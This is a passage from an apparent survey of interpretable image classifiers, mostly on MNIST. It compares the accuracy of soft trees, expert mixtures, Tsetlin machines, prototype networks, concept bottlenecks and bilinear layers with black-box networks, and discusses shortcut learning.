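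Even eight filters are harder to read than eight questions about single pixels, because each filter is a weighted sum of 784 pixels, so one path involves 6,272 weights. The thesis *Learning Tree-Based Models with Gradient Descent* (2026) concludes that soft splits on combinations of inputs usually make a tree much less interpretable, especially at the level of individual splits.

*Improving the Interpretability of Deep Neural Networks with Knowledge Distillation* (2018) distilled a CNN with 99.25% accuracy into ordinary decision trees. At every depth tested, the distilled tree was more accurate than one trained on the labels alone. The experiments stopped at depth 10 because deeper trees are extremely hard for people to understand. Even a tree of depth 10 can have 1,024 leaves, so a reader may be able to follow only part of it at a time.

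Distillation also left a gap on other tasks. In recognizing capital letters from numerical measurements, it raised the accuracy of Frosst and Hinton's soft tree from 78.0% to 81.0%, while the group of networks the tree learned from reached 95.9%.

Later researchers have improved the training of such trees. The usual approach is to train a soft tree by gradient descent and then use a hard version, in which each node picks a single branch. *Approximation-Free Differentiable Oblique Decision Trees* (2026) points out that the hard tree differs slightly from the one that training optimized. Its method, DTSemNet, avoids this mismatch and produces more accurate trees than earlier methods, significantly so in classification.

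Another line of work makes the nodes and leaves more powerful. Liu, Ajirak and Djurić (2023), in *Gaussian Process-Gated Hierarchical Mixtures of Experts*, replaced the linear filters with nonlinear functions and let the leaves respond to the image. Their best trees were at most four levels high, even on very large datasets. They describe two training objectives. One encourages each leaf to favour one class, which makes the tree easier to explain. The other can give more accurate results, but every leaf becomes a generalist for all classes, so even a short tree may be hard to read.

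### Mixtures of linear experts and the cheating router

A linear model of digits gives each pixel ten weights, one per digit, and picks the digit with the highest weighted sum. A person can view the weights as ten pictures that show where ink counts for or against each digit. A single linear model has to use the same weights for every 4, however it slants. A mixture of experts avoids this by using many small models, called experts, and a router that assigns each image to an expert.

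*Interpretable Mixture of Experts* (Ismail, Arik and colleagues, 2022) develops a mixture-of-experts model with interpretable experts for tabular and time-series data, and reports accuracy comparable to that of deep networks in many cases. *Implicit Mixture of Interpretable Experts for Global and Local Interpretability* (Elazar and Taylor, 2022) adapts the idea to MNIST, where anyone can inspect the experts by eye.

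The router is a CNN called the encoder. For each image, it produces a short list of numbers, and a simple rule converts the list into a binary code by replacing every negative number with −1 and every other number with 1. A code of length 4 can take 2⁴ = 16 values, so it can select one of 16 experts, and a code of length 16 can select one of 65,536. A second network, the decoder, converts the code into the weights of a linear expert, which then classifies the image. Because the decoder generates the experts on demand, making the code longer adds experts with almost no extra computation.

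Elazar and Taylor found that the basic version failed because each expert always gave the same answer, whatever the image. In their version of the data, background pixels always have the value −1, so an expert with large negative weights on the background for the digit 9 adds a large constant to the score for 9. The encoder had learned to recognize the digits by itself and sent each image to an expert that gave the right answer, which Elazar and Taylor call cheating. Someone who asked why the awkward 4 became a 9 would find an expert that calls every image a 9, and would learn nothing about the image.

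Such a mixture can be very accurate, so test accuracy does not expose the problem. The thesis *methods of training task decompositions* also found that the usual way of training a mixture of experts does not guarantee an intuitive division of the work and can "fail spectacularly" even on MNIST. A similar problem affects methods in which one network selects a few pixels and another classifies the image from those pixels alone. According to *Have We Learned to Explain?* (2021), one such method can encode the answer in a single selected feature, and another encoded some 1s and 7s by selecting few pixels or none. *Local Feature Selection without Label or Feature Leakage* (2024) proposes a remedy that selects parts of the image step by step and estimates when it has enough.

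To address this, Elazar and Taylor gave every expert its own readable router, a linear function that scores an image. They trained each router to output 1 for an image that the encoder sent to its expert and 0 for a random image that the encoder sent elsewhere. The encoder and the routers learn to agree, which pushes the encoder towards groups that a weighted sum of pixels can recognize. With this and the other training terms, the experts specialized in variants of digits; for example, one handled digits that slant to the left and another handled digits that slant to the right.

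The encoder is no longer necessary after training, because Elazar and Taylor generated every expert and every readable router once and stored them. For a new image, all the routers compute their scores, and the model blends the answers of the eight experts with the highest scores, giving more weight to higher scores. The whole decision therefore consists of linear functions and a blending rule. Using fewer than eight experts noticeably reduced accuracy.

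The table gives test accuracy for different numbers of experts. Each expert needs eleven pictures, ten for its digit weights and one for its router. The mixtures in the last column have the same readable form, but Elazar and Taylor trained them directly, without an encoder or decoder.

| Experts | Pictures to inspect | Encoder chooses the expert | Fully readable | Fully readable, trained directly |
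|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 176 | 95.63% | 96.46% | 97.56% |
| 256 | 2,816 | 98.10% | 98.32% | 97.96% |
| 4,096 | 45,056 | 98.44% | 98.48% | 98.30% |
| 65,536 | 720,896 | 98.76% | 98.82% | 98.19% |
| Unlimited | – | 99.41% | – | – |

In the unlimited version, the encoder's numbers keep their exact values instead of becoming 1 or −1, so every image can have its own expert.

### Does only global interpretability cost accuracy?

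Elazar and Taylor concluded that there is a clear trade-off between accuracy and global interpretability but none between accuracy and local interpretability. A person can inspect all 16 experts of the smallest mixture to learn how it treats any image, but its fully readable form is 2.95 points less accurate than the unlimited version. With 65,536 experts the difference is 0.59 points, but there are 700,000 pictures, too many for a person to inspect. The unlimited version is as accurate as a typical black box, and a person can still view the linear function that classified a given image.

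The figures support a link between the number of experts and accuracy. They also show that readable routing does not reduce accuracy, because the fully readable form was slightly more accurate than the encoder's choices at every size. But the training method accounts for part of the 2.95-point loss. When Elazar and Taylor trained a mixture of 16 experts directly, it reached 97.56%, which reduces the loss to 1.85 points. Direct training did worse for larger mixtures because of overfitting. With 65,536 experts, it gave 99.99% accuracy on the training images but only 98.19% on the test images.

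A later thesis by Elazar, *Implicit Mixtures of Experts for Rigorous Interpretable Machine Learning*, revises the first half of the conclusion. It describes two variants that exploit properties of natural images and match black-box accuracy on MNIST with mixtures small enough for a person to inspect every expert. The variants remained less accurate than a black box on Fashion-MNIST (clothing images in the same format as MNIST) and CIFAR-10 (small colour photographs in ten classes). Global interpretability therefore need not reduce accuracy on MNIST, but the 2022 finding still holds for harder images.

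The second half of the conclusion is weaker than it sounds, because a separate linear function for every image is hardly a restriction. Let f(x) be the ten scores that any black box gives to an image x. The weights

W(x) = f(x)xᵀ / (x·x)

define a linear function that gives exactly those scores for that image, since W(x)x = f(x). Any classifier can therefore take this form without losing accuracy, but the weights would only be copies of the image itself, scaled up or down. In the terms of learning theory, the set of interpretable models has become as large as the set of all models, so no cost can arise.

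Elazar and Taylor's experts are more informative than these artificial weights. For several 8s, the experts' weights correctly showed that erasing the left sides of both loops would turn the image into a 3. The experts in the unlimited version also looked much like those in the mixture of 65,536, so they probably apply to more than one image. They show how the chosen function scores the image, but not why the encoder and decoder, which remain a black box, produced that function.

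Elazar's thesis proposes measuring the quality of a local explanation by the number of experts in the mixture, with fewer being better, presumably because a person learns more from an expert that covers more images. By that measure, local interpretability also reduces accuracy, since adding experts raises accuracy but lowers the quality of each explanation. In these experiments, keeping the description short reduces accuracy, whether the person wants to understand the whole model or a single decision.

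### Adding up the evidence pixel by pixel

Another of Elazar's models classifies an image by asking how probable it would be if it showed each digit in turn. Elazar (2022), in *Conditional Autoregressors are Interpretable Classifiers*, trained a network to predict each pixel from the pixels before it, row by row, given the digit. For a digit y and an image with pixels x₁ to x₇₈₄, Bayes' rule gives

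P(y | x) ∝ P(y) × P(x₁ | y) × P(x₂ | x₁, y) × … × P(x₇₈₄ | x₁, …, x₇₈₃, y).

The classifier evaluates the right-hand side for all ten digits and picks the digit with the highest value. Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum, so each pixel contributes separately to the score, and a heat map can display these contributions. This heat map shows the actual terms of the calculation, unlike a post-hoc one. In one image of an 8, the pixels on the left of the upper loop counted strongly against a 3, because a 3 has a gap there.

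The classifier reached 95.45% on the test images, against 99.45% for an ordinary ResNet. Its test accuracy began to fall after only five passes over the training data, a sign of overfitting. Elazar then used distillation, training a second classifier of the same kind on the training images plus the MNIST test images with labels assigned by the ResNet. The second classifier reached 99.44%.

The second classifier was trained on every image in its test, so its 99.44% shows that this kind of model can reproduce a ResNet's answers on its training images, not that it is accurate on new ones. This supports Elazar's view that overfitting, rather than a lack of expressive power, caused the loss of accuracy. That loss is still 4 points, which is a slight underestimate because 95.45% was the highest test accuracy reached during training. The distilled model could still be used to explain a ResNet's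 answers on a fixed collection of images, but a person would have to trust a deep network for the probability of each pixel.

Elazar also cites a result by Ravuri and Vinyals, in which a classifier of this type reached 64% accuracy on CIFAR-10, compared with 93% for a standard classifier. *Your VAR Model is Secretly an Efficient and Explainable Generative Classifier* (2025) and *Revisiting Autoregressive Models for Generative Image Classification* (2026) continue research on this approach with newer image generators.

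### Rules that vote

Tsetlin machines, which Ole-Christoffer Granmo introduced in 2018, use rules that a person could write down in words. The machine first converts each pixel to black or white. Each rule, called a clause, is a list of conditions that must all hold, such as "these two pixels have ink and that one has none". Each clause that matches the image votes for or against a digit, often with a learned weight, and the machine picks the digit with the highest total. For the awkward 4, a person could list the clauses that voted for 9 and see which pixels they required.

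The model learns by reward and penalty instead of gradient descent. Each clause has a small counter for every possible condition. Training moves the counter up or down after each example, and the clause includes the condition once the counter passes the halfway mark. A convolutional version applies each clause to small patches of the image, so a clause can match the same pattern of strokes in more than one place.

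In *torchtsetlin*, Thambawita, Halvorsen and Granmo (2026) tested six software libraries for Tsetlin machines under the same published settings. The basic machine, with 2,000 clauses per digit (20,000 in total), reached about 98% accuracy on MNIST in nearly all of them. The convolutional version, which uses 10-by-10-pixel patches, averaged 99.11% over five runs with their own library. This is 0.52 points below VGG-11's 99.63%.

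Adding more rules did little to improve accuracy. In a separate set of runs, Thambawita and colleagues varied the number of rules (clauses) per digit in the convolutional machine from 1,000 to 64,000. Accuracy stayed between 99.02% and 99.29% when the machine trained on at most 64 images at a time.

Much smaller Tsetlin machines lose only a little more accuracy. In *Loss-Guided Tsetlin Machines*, Shende, Helin and colleagues (2026) let all ten digits share 1,000 convolutional clauses and reached an average accuracy of 98.75% over ten runs. A new training rule that minimizes an explicit loss function gave 98.55%, but it reduced the average gap between the machine's confidence and its actual accuracy from 0.0056 to 0.0016. A user who wants to know which images need a second look may prefer the slightly less accurate machine.

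It is less clear whether anyone can understand 1,000 voting clauses. A clause for a patch of 10 by 10 pixels can draw on 272 possible conditions, covering the presence or absence of ink and the position of the patch. In *A Methodology for Transparent Logic-Based Classification Using a Multi-Task Convolutional Tsetlin Machine*, Shende, Granmo and colleagues (2025) caution that a single clause cannot explain a prediction without the others. They therefore combined the clauses into pictures, using a machine with 2,500 shared clauses and an accuracy of 98.5%. The picture for a single image shows exactly which pixels the matching clauses required, but the picture for a digit class is only approximate because a convolutional clause can match at several positions. Here too, local interpretability is stronger than global interpretability, even though every rule can be inspected.

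The simplicity of the rules also saves energy. Tunheim, Zheng and colleagues (2025) built a chip that classifies MNIST images with 97.42% accuracy, using 8.6 billionths of a joule per image (*An All-digital 8.6-nJ/Frame 65-nm Tsetlin Machine Image Classification Accelerator*).

Recent work has greatly reduced the number of rules needed to classify clothing images. *Fuzzy-Pattern Tsetlin Machine* (2025) reports 93% accuracy on Fashion-MNIST with 20 rules, called clauses, per class, where an earlier machine needed 8,000. Fixed filters detect edges before the clauses apply, so the clauses refer to edges instead of pixels. A version with 8,000 clauses per class and extra distorted training images reached 94.68%.

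The results are weaker on colour photographs. For seven attributes of celebrity faces, such as smiling, Shende and colleagues measured an average accuracy of 86.50% with 25,000 clauses, against 88.82% for a ResNet. On CIFAR-10, *Uncertainty Quantification in the Tsetlin Machine* (2025) reports a best Tsetlin accuracy of 82.8%, from a combination of several machines, and gives an expected range of only 60% to 70% for a single convolutional machine. Compared with the 93% that Elazar cites for a standard classifier, the combination is about 10 points less accurate and the single machine at least 23 points less accurate.

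## Digit networks that reason through prototypes or concepts

Some designs use a CNN to process the image and make only the last stage readable. That stage bases the final decision on something a person can inspect, such as a comparison with example digits or a list of named features. These networks can match the accuracy of ordinary CNNs of similar size almost exactly on MNIST. Researchers disagree about how much a person learns from a readable last stage when its inputs come from a black box.

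### Fifteen prototype digits

Li, Liu and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Learning for Case-Based Reasoning through Prototypes*, built a network that classifies a digit by its distance from 15 learned examples, or prototypes. It works in four steps:

1. An encoder, which is a CNN with four layers, compresses the 784 pixels of an image x into a code f(x) of 40 numbers.
2. Each prototype p_j is also a list of 40 numbers. The network computes the squared distance d_j = ‖f(x) − p_j‖² between the image's code and every prototype.
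3. A matrix W of 10 by 15 weights turns the distances into one score per digit, score_k = Σ_j W_kj d_j.
4. The digit with the highest score is the answer.

A decoder, which is a second CNN, turns codes back into images. It isn't used for classification, but it can turn the prototypes into images too. Most of these images look like real handwriting, and they include three 6s with differently shaped loops.

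Each prototype usually has a large negative weight for the digit it resembles, so an image far from the prototype gets a low score for that digit. The prototype that looks like a 4 has a weight of −21.75 for 4 and 0.78 for 9. The one that looks like a 9 has −18.10 for 9 and −1.05 for 4. Suppose the awkward 4 with the almost closed top is at a distance of 0.5 from the first and 0.4 from the second. These two prototypes then contribute

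score for 4: (−21.75 × 0.5) + (−1.05 × 0.4) = −11.30

score for 9: (0.78 × 0.5) + (−18.10 × 0.4) = −6.85

and, unless the other 13 prototypes tip the balance, the answer is 9. A person can trace the mistake to two drawings and two distances.

Training minimizes a loss with four terms:

L = E + 0.05 R + 0.05 R₁ + 0.05 R₂.

- E is the classification loss, which is high when the network gives the correct digit a low probability.
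- R is the average squared difference between an image and the decoder's reconstruction of it.
- R₁ is the average squared distance from each prototype to the code of the nearest training image. It keeps the prototypes realistic.
- R₂ is the average squared distance from the code of each training image to the nearest prototype. It spreads the prototypes across the data.

Li and colleagues tested the last two terms on computer-drawn cars. Without R₁, the prototypes no longer looked like real images, and without R₂, some of them were near-copies of each other.

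The network reached 99.22% accuracy on the MNIST test images. To test whether the prototypes and decoder reduced accuracy, Li and colleagues trained two comparison networks. One had an ordinary layer in place of the prototypes and reached 99.24%. The other also lacked the decoder, which made it a plain CNN about as complex as LeNet-5, and reached 99.23%. The prototype network therefore made one or two more mistakes in 10,000 than the comparison networks. Li and colleagues concluded that their design does not hinder prediction, "at least not in this case".

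That caution is sensible because the evidence from other data is thinner. On Fashion-MNIST, the network reached 89.95%, within the range of 87.6% to 92.5% for standard CNNs of similar complexity. On the car images, where the task was to identify the viewing angle, it scored 93.5% against the comparison network's 94.2%, a difference of one image out of 154. The MNIST comparison networks were also small. The network's MNIST accuracy is 0.41 percentage points below VGG-11's 99.63%, although a larger encoder might narrow the gap.

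### The opaque distance

A person can read the 15 drawings and the 150 weights, but not the distances, because a black-box encoder produces them. The explanation doesn't show why the code of the awkward 4 is closer to the prototype for 9. On this view, the network matches a CNN's accuracy because it is a CNN whose last step is readable.

In the extreme case, the encoder could recognize the digit by itself, like Elazar and Taylor's cheating router, and give every 4 the same code, a copy of the prototype for 4. The distances to the prototypes would then explain nothing about how the network recognized the digit.

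The decoder is part of the reply to this objection. If every 4 had the same code, the decoder could draw only one 4, and the reconstruction term R would be large. In the trained network, the typical reconstruction error was about 7% of the brightness range per pixel, so the codes preserve much of the detail in each image. One test image of a 6 was at clearly different distances from the three prototypes for 6, which suggests that the encoder distinguishes styles of handwriting as well as digits. Li and colleagues add that their prototypes, unlike a post-hoc explanation, are part of the calculation. They claim only that a person can "partially trace the path of classification".

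The nearest-neighbour method uses a readable distance, comparing images pixel by pixel, but it reached only 97.05% accuracy. Li and colleagues credit the learned distance for their network's accuracy. Their experiment is therefore good evidence that a readable last step barely lowers accuracy on MNIST, but it does not test how much a readable distance would lower it.

*Minimal Sufficient Representations for Self-interpretable Deep Neural Networks* (Tan, Liu and Lin, 2026) argues that prototype layers and similar components often reduce accuracy, and makes the network's first step readable instead. That step combines the inputs into weighted sums, and training removes the inputs and sums that contribute little. On digits, the remaining sums pick out characteristic strokes. An ordinary deep network then turns the sums into an answer. Because the first step can pass every pixel through unchanged,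 the design does not limit what the model can express. But the second step is still a black box, so a person can see what information the network uses but not how it reaches a decision.

### From digits to bird photographs

Chen, Li and colleagues (2018), in *This Looks Like That*, extended the prototype idea to photographs of 200 bird species. Their network, ProtoPNet, compares parts of an image instead of the whole. A CNN turns the photograph into a grid of 7 by 7 codes, one for each patch. Every species has ten prototypes, which represent parts such as a head or a wing, so there are 2,000 in total. For each prototype, the network finds the patch with the highest similarity,

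similarity = log((d² + 1) / (d² + ε)),

where d is the distance between the two codes and ε is a small constant. The similarity is high when d is close to zero and falls towards zero as d grows. A final linear layer adds up the weighted similarities like a scoring sheet. For one photograph of a red-bellied woodpecker, the head earned a similarity of 6.499 and the wing 4.392.

During training, ProtoPNet moves each prototype onto the code of the nearest patch from a training photograph of the same species. That patch serves as the prototype's picture, so every prototype corresponds to a real image. ProtoPNet has no decoder, because the earlier digit network's decoder failed to produce realistic prototypes for natural photographs. Without a decoder, it also lacks the reconstruction term that had pushed the digit network's codes to preserve what an image looks like.

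Chen and colleagues built ProtoPNet on six standard CNNs and compared each version with the same CNN without prototypes. The table gives average accuracy on cropped photographs. A negative cost means ProtoPNet was more accurate.

| Base network | Black box | ProtoPNet | Accuracy cost (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-16 | 74.6% | 76.1% | −1.5 |
| VGG-19 | 75.1% | 78.0% | −2.9 |
| ResNet-34 | 82.3% | 79.2% | 3.1 |
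| ResNet-152 | 81.5% | 78.0% | 3.5 |
| DenseNet-121 | 80.5% | 80.2% | 0.3 |
| DenseNet-161 | 82.2% | 80.1% | 2.1 |

The prototypes helped the two weakest base networks and hurt the other four. The best black box in the table beats the best ProtoPNet by 2.1 points, a loss of accuracy on birds that did not appear on digits. Chen and colleagues raised the accuracy to 84.8% by adding the scores of three ProtoPNets. The combined model has three times as many prototypes to read, and combining three black boxes would probably have raised their accuracy too. On uncropped photographs, a combination of three ProtoPNets reached 80.8%, while the best model in their comparison reached 86.5%.

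Later designs narrowed the gap. *ProtoTree*, from *Neural Prototype Trees for Interpretable Fine-grained Image Recognition* (2020), arranges the prototypes in a decision tree and needs a tenth as many as ProtoPNet. It was more accurate than ProtoPNet on birds and cars, and an ensemble of five trees came close to the best black boxes, which led its developers to question whether a trade-off exists. *Deformable ProtoPNet* (2021), whose prototypes have parts that can shift position, reached 86.4% accuracy on uncropped bird photographs.

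In *This looks like what?*, Elhadri, Michalski and colleagues (2025) reviewed 53 papers on prototype models and listed "non-competitive predictive performance" among the reasons people still prefer black boxes. Developers mostly test these models on clean photographs of birds and cars, but the survey also considers how they handle noise, altered images and other kinds of task. It finds that nobody knows how to choose the number of prototypes, since a smaller set is easier to read but a larger one tends to give better predictions.

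### Whether the prototypes mean what they seem to

An explanation of the form "this looks like that" is useful only if the two patches also look alike to a person. In *This Looks Like That... Does it?*, Hoffmann, Fanconi and colleagues (2021) showed that ProtoPNet can match patches that do not. They took bird photographs that ProtoPNet classified correctly and added noise too faint for people to notice. ProtoPNet still classified the birds correctly, but it now matched a prototype of a bird's head to the bird's stomach, with a higher similarity than it had found for the real head before.

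Such noise has to be designed, but in their second experiment Hoffmann and colleagues used ordinary JPEG compression. They strongly compressed the photographs of 100 of the 200 species and trained ProtoPNet on the mixture. For test images of these species, similarity scores fell sharply when they supplied the uncompressed version, although the two versions look almost the same. The network had learned to use traces of the compression, and this was not visible in the prototypes. A hospital that collects scans from several machines could face the same problem. Hoffmann and colleagues do not dispute that prototypes are generally useful. They found that training on altered images made the explanations more robust but lowered accuracy.

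Studies with people have also found a mismatch. In *HIVE* (2021), participants rated how similar image patches were to ProtoTree's prototypes, and their ratings had almost no correlation (0.06) with the model's scores. There was no significant link for ProtoPNet either. *On the Interpretability of Part-Prototype Based Classifiers* (2023) objects that the participants had to give fine-grained ratings of vague qualities and did not see the prototypes in the way the model uses them. This objection makes the exact figures less reliable, but another experiment supports the same conclusion. In *This Looks Like Those* (2023), people who saw ProtoPNet's explanations answered 51.5% of the study's questions correctly, which was not significantly better than guessing. People shown several example patches for each prototype answered 62.1% correctly.

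*Birds look like cars* (2025) describes a prototype network that classifies bird species with 85% accuracy although all its prototypes are pictures of cars. The researchers deliberately manipulated the network to get this result, so it is not what normal training produces. It still shows that high accuracy is no evidence that the prototypes are meaningful. The encoder can do the recognition by itself, which supports the objection to the digit network.

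Attempts to make the prototypes more meaningful sometimes reduce accuracy. When a prototype mixes several visual features, the method in *Personalized Interpretability* (2025) splits it into prototypes with a single meaning each. On artificial bird images, accuracy fell as the number of splits grew. Elhadri and colleagues report that human feedback can also lower accuracy when the network relies on features that people do not find intuitive. One exception is *Diverse by Design*, in which Lin (2026) ties each prototype to its own attention unit to discourage duplicates. Lin reports 81.69% accuracy on birds and the best overall balance of accuracy and prototype quality among the prototype methods tested.

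A readable last step can therefore leave accuracy almost unchanged, while prototypes that match human judgement may reduce it more. *ProtoSSL* (2026), a study of heart recordings with seven final-year medical students, concludes that researchers have to measure this match separately for every model, because models that predict better do not always have prototypes that people prefer.

### Concept bottlenecks and MNIST-Addition

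A concept bottleneck model uses named concepts instead of prototypes. One part of the model, usually a neural network, predicts from the image whether each concept is present, and a second part predicts the image's label from the concepts alone. The training images are also labeled with the concepts they contain, so the concept named "closed loop" is supposed to correspond to a closed loop in the image. A person can then see which concepts led to an answer and correct any that were predicted wrongly.

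The accuracy of such a model depends on its list of concepts. If the list for digits contained only "closed loop at the top" and "long vertical stroke", the second part of the model could not distinguish a 9 from a 4 with a closed top, however well the first part worked. Debot and Marra (2025), in *Quantifying the Accuracy–Interpretability Trade-Off in Concept-Based Sidechannel Models*, note that people can rarely list every relevant concept, so some loss of accuracy relative to black-box models is usually inevitable.

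In MNIST-Addition, the list of concepts is complete. Each input is a pair of MNIST images, the concepts are the two digits, and the label is their sum, from 0 to 18. A model that reads both digits correctly has all the information it needs, so any remaining loss of accuracy must come from the second part, which predicts the label from the concepts.

Debot and Marra distinguish two ways a concept model can be interpretable. It has representation interpretability if it makes predictions using only concepts with a human meaning. It has functional interpretability if a person can read the rule that turns the concepts into a label, such as a linear formula or a small set of logical rules. A bottleneck that feeds named digits into a neural network has the first property but not the second.

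### Accuracy through a side channel

Many newer models add a side channel, which carries extra numbers from the image to the final step, bypassing the concepts. This removes the limit on accuracy, because the side channel can supply whatever the concepts leave out, but it can also supply the whole answer. Debot and Marra give the example of a side channel with a single number that encodes the label. The final linear formula would be easy to read, but it would show only that the answer depends on that number.

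To measure how much a model relies on its side channel, they run it twice on each input. The first run is normal. In the second, they replace the side channel's content with a value that does not depend on the image, so that only the concepts can influence the result. The Sidechannel Independence Score is the share of inputs on which the two answers agree:

SIS = P[normal answer = answer from concepts alone].

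A score of 60% means switching off the side channel changes the answer for 40% of inputs. Debot and Marra also add a penalty to the training loss for differences between the two runs. By varying the penalty's strength, they can plot accuracy against the score for each type of model.

On MNIST-Addition the curves depend on the final step:

- If the final step is a neural network, models can reach high accuracy with almost no use of the side channel. Without the penalty, however, the most accurate models relied on it heavily, although the digits alone were enough.
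- If the final step is linear, models are either very accurate and entirely dependent on the side channel, or independent of it and very inaccurate.
- A model with learned logical rules did no better than the linear ones at first. When Debot and Marra gave it rules taken from decision trees, it came close to perfect on both measures.

The linear models fail because they treat every possible sum as a separate yes-or-no question. For the sum 1, the score must be positive for the pairs 0 + 1 and 1 + 0, and negative for 0 + 0 and 1 + 1. A linear score adds a number for the first digit, a number for the second and a constant. The scores of the first two pairs therefore have the same total as the scores of the last two, and that total cannot be both positive and negative. The side channel solves this problem by supplying combinations of digits that the linear formula cannot represent.

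A different linear formula would not need that help. If the digits are a and b, give each possible sum s the score

2s(a + b) − s².

This score is highest when s = a + b, so a linear model that picks the highest score can add perfectly. The steep trade-off in the linear curves therefore comes partly from the form of the output, and a readable model of addition need not lose that much accuracy.

The first result is more worrying for people who use such models, because it shows that a side channel can take over even when it has nothing to add. Ordinary training rewards only accuracy, so it does not favour the concepts over the side channel. Debot and Marra found something similar in photographs of celebrities, where the concepts are facial attributes and do not fully determine the answer. Their most accurate linear model without the penalty reached 84.94%, and many of its largest weights for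 judging whether a person is young belonged to unnamed side-channel numbers. With the penalty, the large weights moved to concepts such as grey hair, which made the formula much more readable, and accuracy was 0.19 points lower, at 84.75%.

### Right sums from wrong digits

Debot and Marra gave their models the correct digits during training. Researchers often use MNIST-Addition without these digit labels, to test whether a network can learn to read digits when the only labels are the sums. A neural network reads each image, a fixed program adds the two digits, and training compares the result with the correct sum. Systems that combine a neural network with fixed rules are called neurosymbolic. The addition step is completely readable, but training doesn't directly check the digits.

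A reasoning shortcut occurs when such a system reaches correct answers from wrongly identified concepts. Xu (2026), in *Reasoning Shortcuts and Value Symmetries*, gives the example of a driving system that confuses pedestrians with red lights. The system still correctly predicts that the car should stop, because both are reasons to stop, but the confusion will carry over to any other task that uses the same concepts.

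Takemura and Inoue (2026), in *Differentiable Logic Programming to Mitigate Reasoning Shortcuts in Neurosymbolic Systems*, studied shortcuts with MNIST-Half, a version of the task that uses only the digits 0 to 4 and four sums: 0 + 0 = 0, 0 + 1 = 1, 2 + 3 = 5 and 2 + 4 = 6. The first two sums fix the readings of 0 and 1. Three readings of the other digits satisfy the last two:

| Digit in the image | Correct reading | First shortcut | Second shortcut |
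|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| 3 | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| 4 | 4 | 3 | 2 |
| Sum for 2 and 3 | 5 | 3 + 2 = 5 | 4 + 1 = 5 |
| Sum for 2 and 4 | 6 | 3 + 3 = 6 | 4 + 2 = 6 |

A system that uses either shortcut would get every sum in this task right, so its test accuracy on sums would be perfect. Takemura and Inoue therefore measured how many individual digits each system read correctly, and then added further sums to the training data to remove the ambiguity:

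| System | Four sums | With 0 + 2 = 2 | With 0 + 3 = 3 and 0 + 4 = 4 as well |
|---|---|---|---|
| NeurASP | 41.1% | 97.4% | 99.3% |
| Takemura and Inoue's method | 41.1% | 68.3% | 99.5% |
| Semantic Loss | 19.1% | 19.1% | 27.1% |
| Logic Tensor Networks | 19.1% | 19.1% | 19.1% |

About 41% of the test images of these five digits are 0s and 1s. The two best scores in the first column therefore match those of a system that reads the 0s and 1s correctly and gets nearly all the other digits wrong. The score of 19.1% matches that of a system that labels every image as 0.

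The fifth sum, 0 + 2 = 2, removes the ambiguity by forcing 2 to mean 2, and the other sums then fix 3 and 4. Only NeurASP improved to almost full accuracy when this sum was added, so training may not find the correct reading even when the rules allow no other. Takemura and Inoue attribute the differences to how each system connects the network's outputs to the rules, since some systems can partly satisfy a rule without committing to any digit.

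A related shortcut is to satisfy an if-then rule by never meeting its condition. Takemura and Inoue removed the labels from all the 6s and instead supplied the rule that an image is a 6 if it looks like a 9 when turned upside down. On the test images of 6s, Semantic Loss always satisfied the rule because it never classified the rotated images as 9s, but it recognized none of the 6s. Takemura and Inoue's method recognized 92.3% of them.

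*Concise and Logically Consistent Conformal Sets for Neuro-Symbolic Concept-Based Models* (2026) points out that the full MNIST-Addition task, with all pairs of digits, has no systematic shortcut of the first kind. Two images of the digit d have the sum 2d, so a network that always reads d as the same digit must read it as d to get the sum right. Small changes to the task can introduce shortcuts. *Constraint-Based Analysis of Reasoning Shortcuts in Neurosymbolic Learning* (2026) traces them to symmetries in the rules, such as those of modular arithmetic. For example, if the label is only the last digit of the sum, a network can read every digit as the digit five places later, counting 0 after 9. It would read 3 + 4 as 8 + 9, which is 17 and still ends in 7.

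Multiplication has a different weak point, because any number times zero is zero. A network that recognizes the 0 in a pair can misread the other digit without changing the product. Xu trained systems on arithmetic with MNIST digits and found 94 cases in which misread digits gave the right answer. In all of them, the correct answer was a product of zero. When Xu changed the rule so that 7 acted as zero, all such cases involved 7 instead. Chance misreadings explain only some of these cases. If each system had misread the two digits independently, at its own usual error rates, there would have been about 6.2 cases per training run, but Xu counted 9.4.

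## Networks decomposed into parts, from digits to language models

Prototype and concept models leave the network that processes the image a black box. Decomposed models are meant to make that network readable too, part by part.

### Three kinds of cost

Dividing a network into readable parts can have three costs:

- A network with a constrained design may be less accurate than an unconstrained one. This is the accuracy cost in the sense used for trees and prototypes.
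- A readable approximation that replaces part of a trained network may add errors. The original network stays as accurate as before, but the version that people can read performs worse.
- Training or running the readable version may take more computation.

More computation can often make up for the accuracy a constrained network loses. For example, an ordinary network might reach 99% accuracy, while a constrained one reaches 98% with the same amount of computation and 99% with ten times as much. A report that a readable network loses no accuracy is therefore incomplete unless it also states how much computation the network used.

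Much of the evidence comes from language models, which predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) in a text. Researchers usually measure a model's performance by its cross-entropy loss, the average of −ln p, where p is the probability the model gave to the token that came next. A lower loss is better. A model that always gave the correct token a probability of 25% would have a loss of 1.39.

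### How a bilinear layer comes apart

An ordinary layer of a neural network computes weighted sums of its inputs and passes each sum through a fixed nonlinear function. One common function, ReLU, replaces negative sums with zero. Which sums become zero depends on the input, so it is hard to tell from the weights alone what the layer will do.

Pearce, Dooms and colleagues (2024), in *Bilinear MLPs Enable Weight-Based Mechanistic Interpretability*, studied a layer without this function. A bilinear layer computes two sets of weighted sums and multiplies them in pairs:

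g(x) = (Wx) ⊙ (Vx).

Here x is the list of inputs, W and V are tables of weights, and ⊙ means multiplying the first sum in one set by the first in the other, the second by the second, and so on. Linear algebra can break down the result exactly, in four steps:

1. Each output is a product of two weighted sums, (w·x)(v·x), where w and v are matching rows of W and V. Multiplying this out gives a term for every pair of inputs, and the weight on x_i x_j is w_i v_j.
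2. These weights form a square matrix. The order of the inputs in a product makes no difference, so averaging the entries for (i, j) and (j, i) leaves the output unchanged and makes the matrix symmetric.
3. The network's score for a digit is a weighted sum of the layer's outputs. Adding up their matrices with the same weights gives one symmetric matrix Q for that digit.
4. Every symmetric matrix has a set of perpendicular directions called eigenvectors, e₁, e₂ and so on, each with a number λ called its eigenvalue. With eigenvectors of length 1, the score is

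xᵀQx = λ₁(e₁·x)² + λ₂(e₂·x)² + …

The simplest example is a layer that multiplies two inputs. With w = (1, 0) and v = (0, 1), the output is x₁x₂. The symmetric matrix has zeros on its diagonal and ½ in the other two places. Its eigenvectors point along (1, 1) and (1, −1), and their eigenvalues are ½ and −½. Scaling the eigenvectors to length 1 contributes another factor of ½, so

x₁x₂ = ¼[(x₁ + x₂)² − (x₁ − x₂)²].

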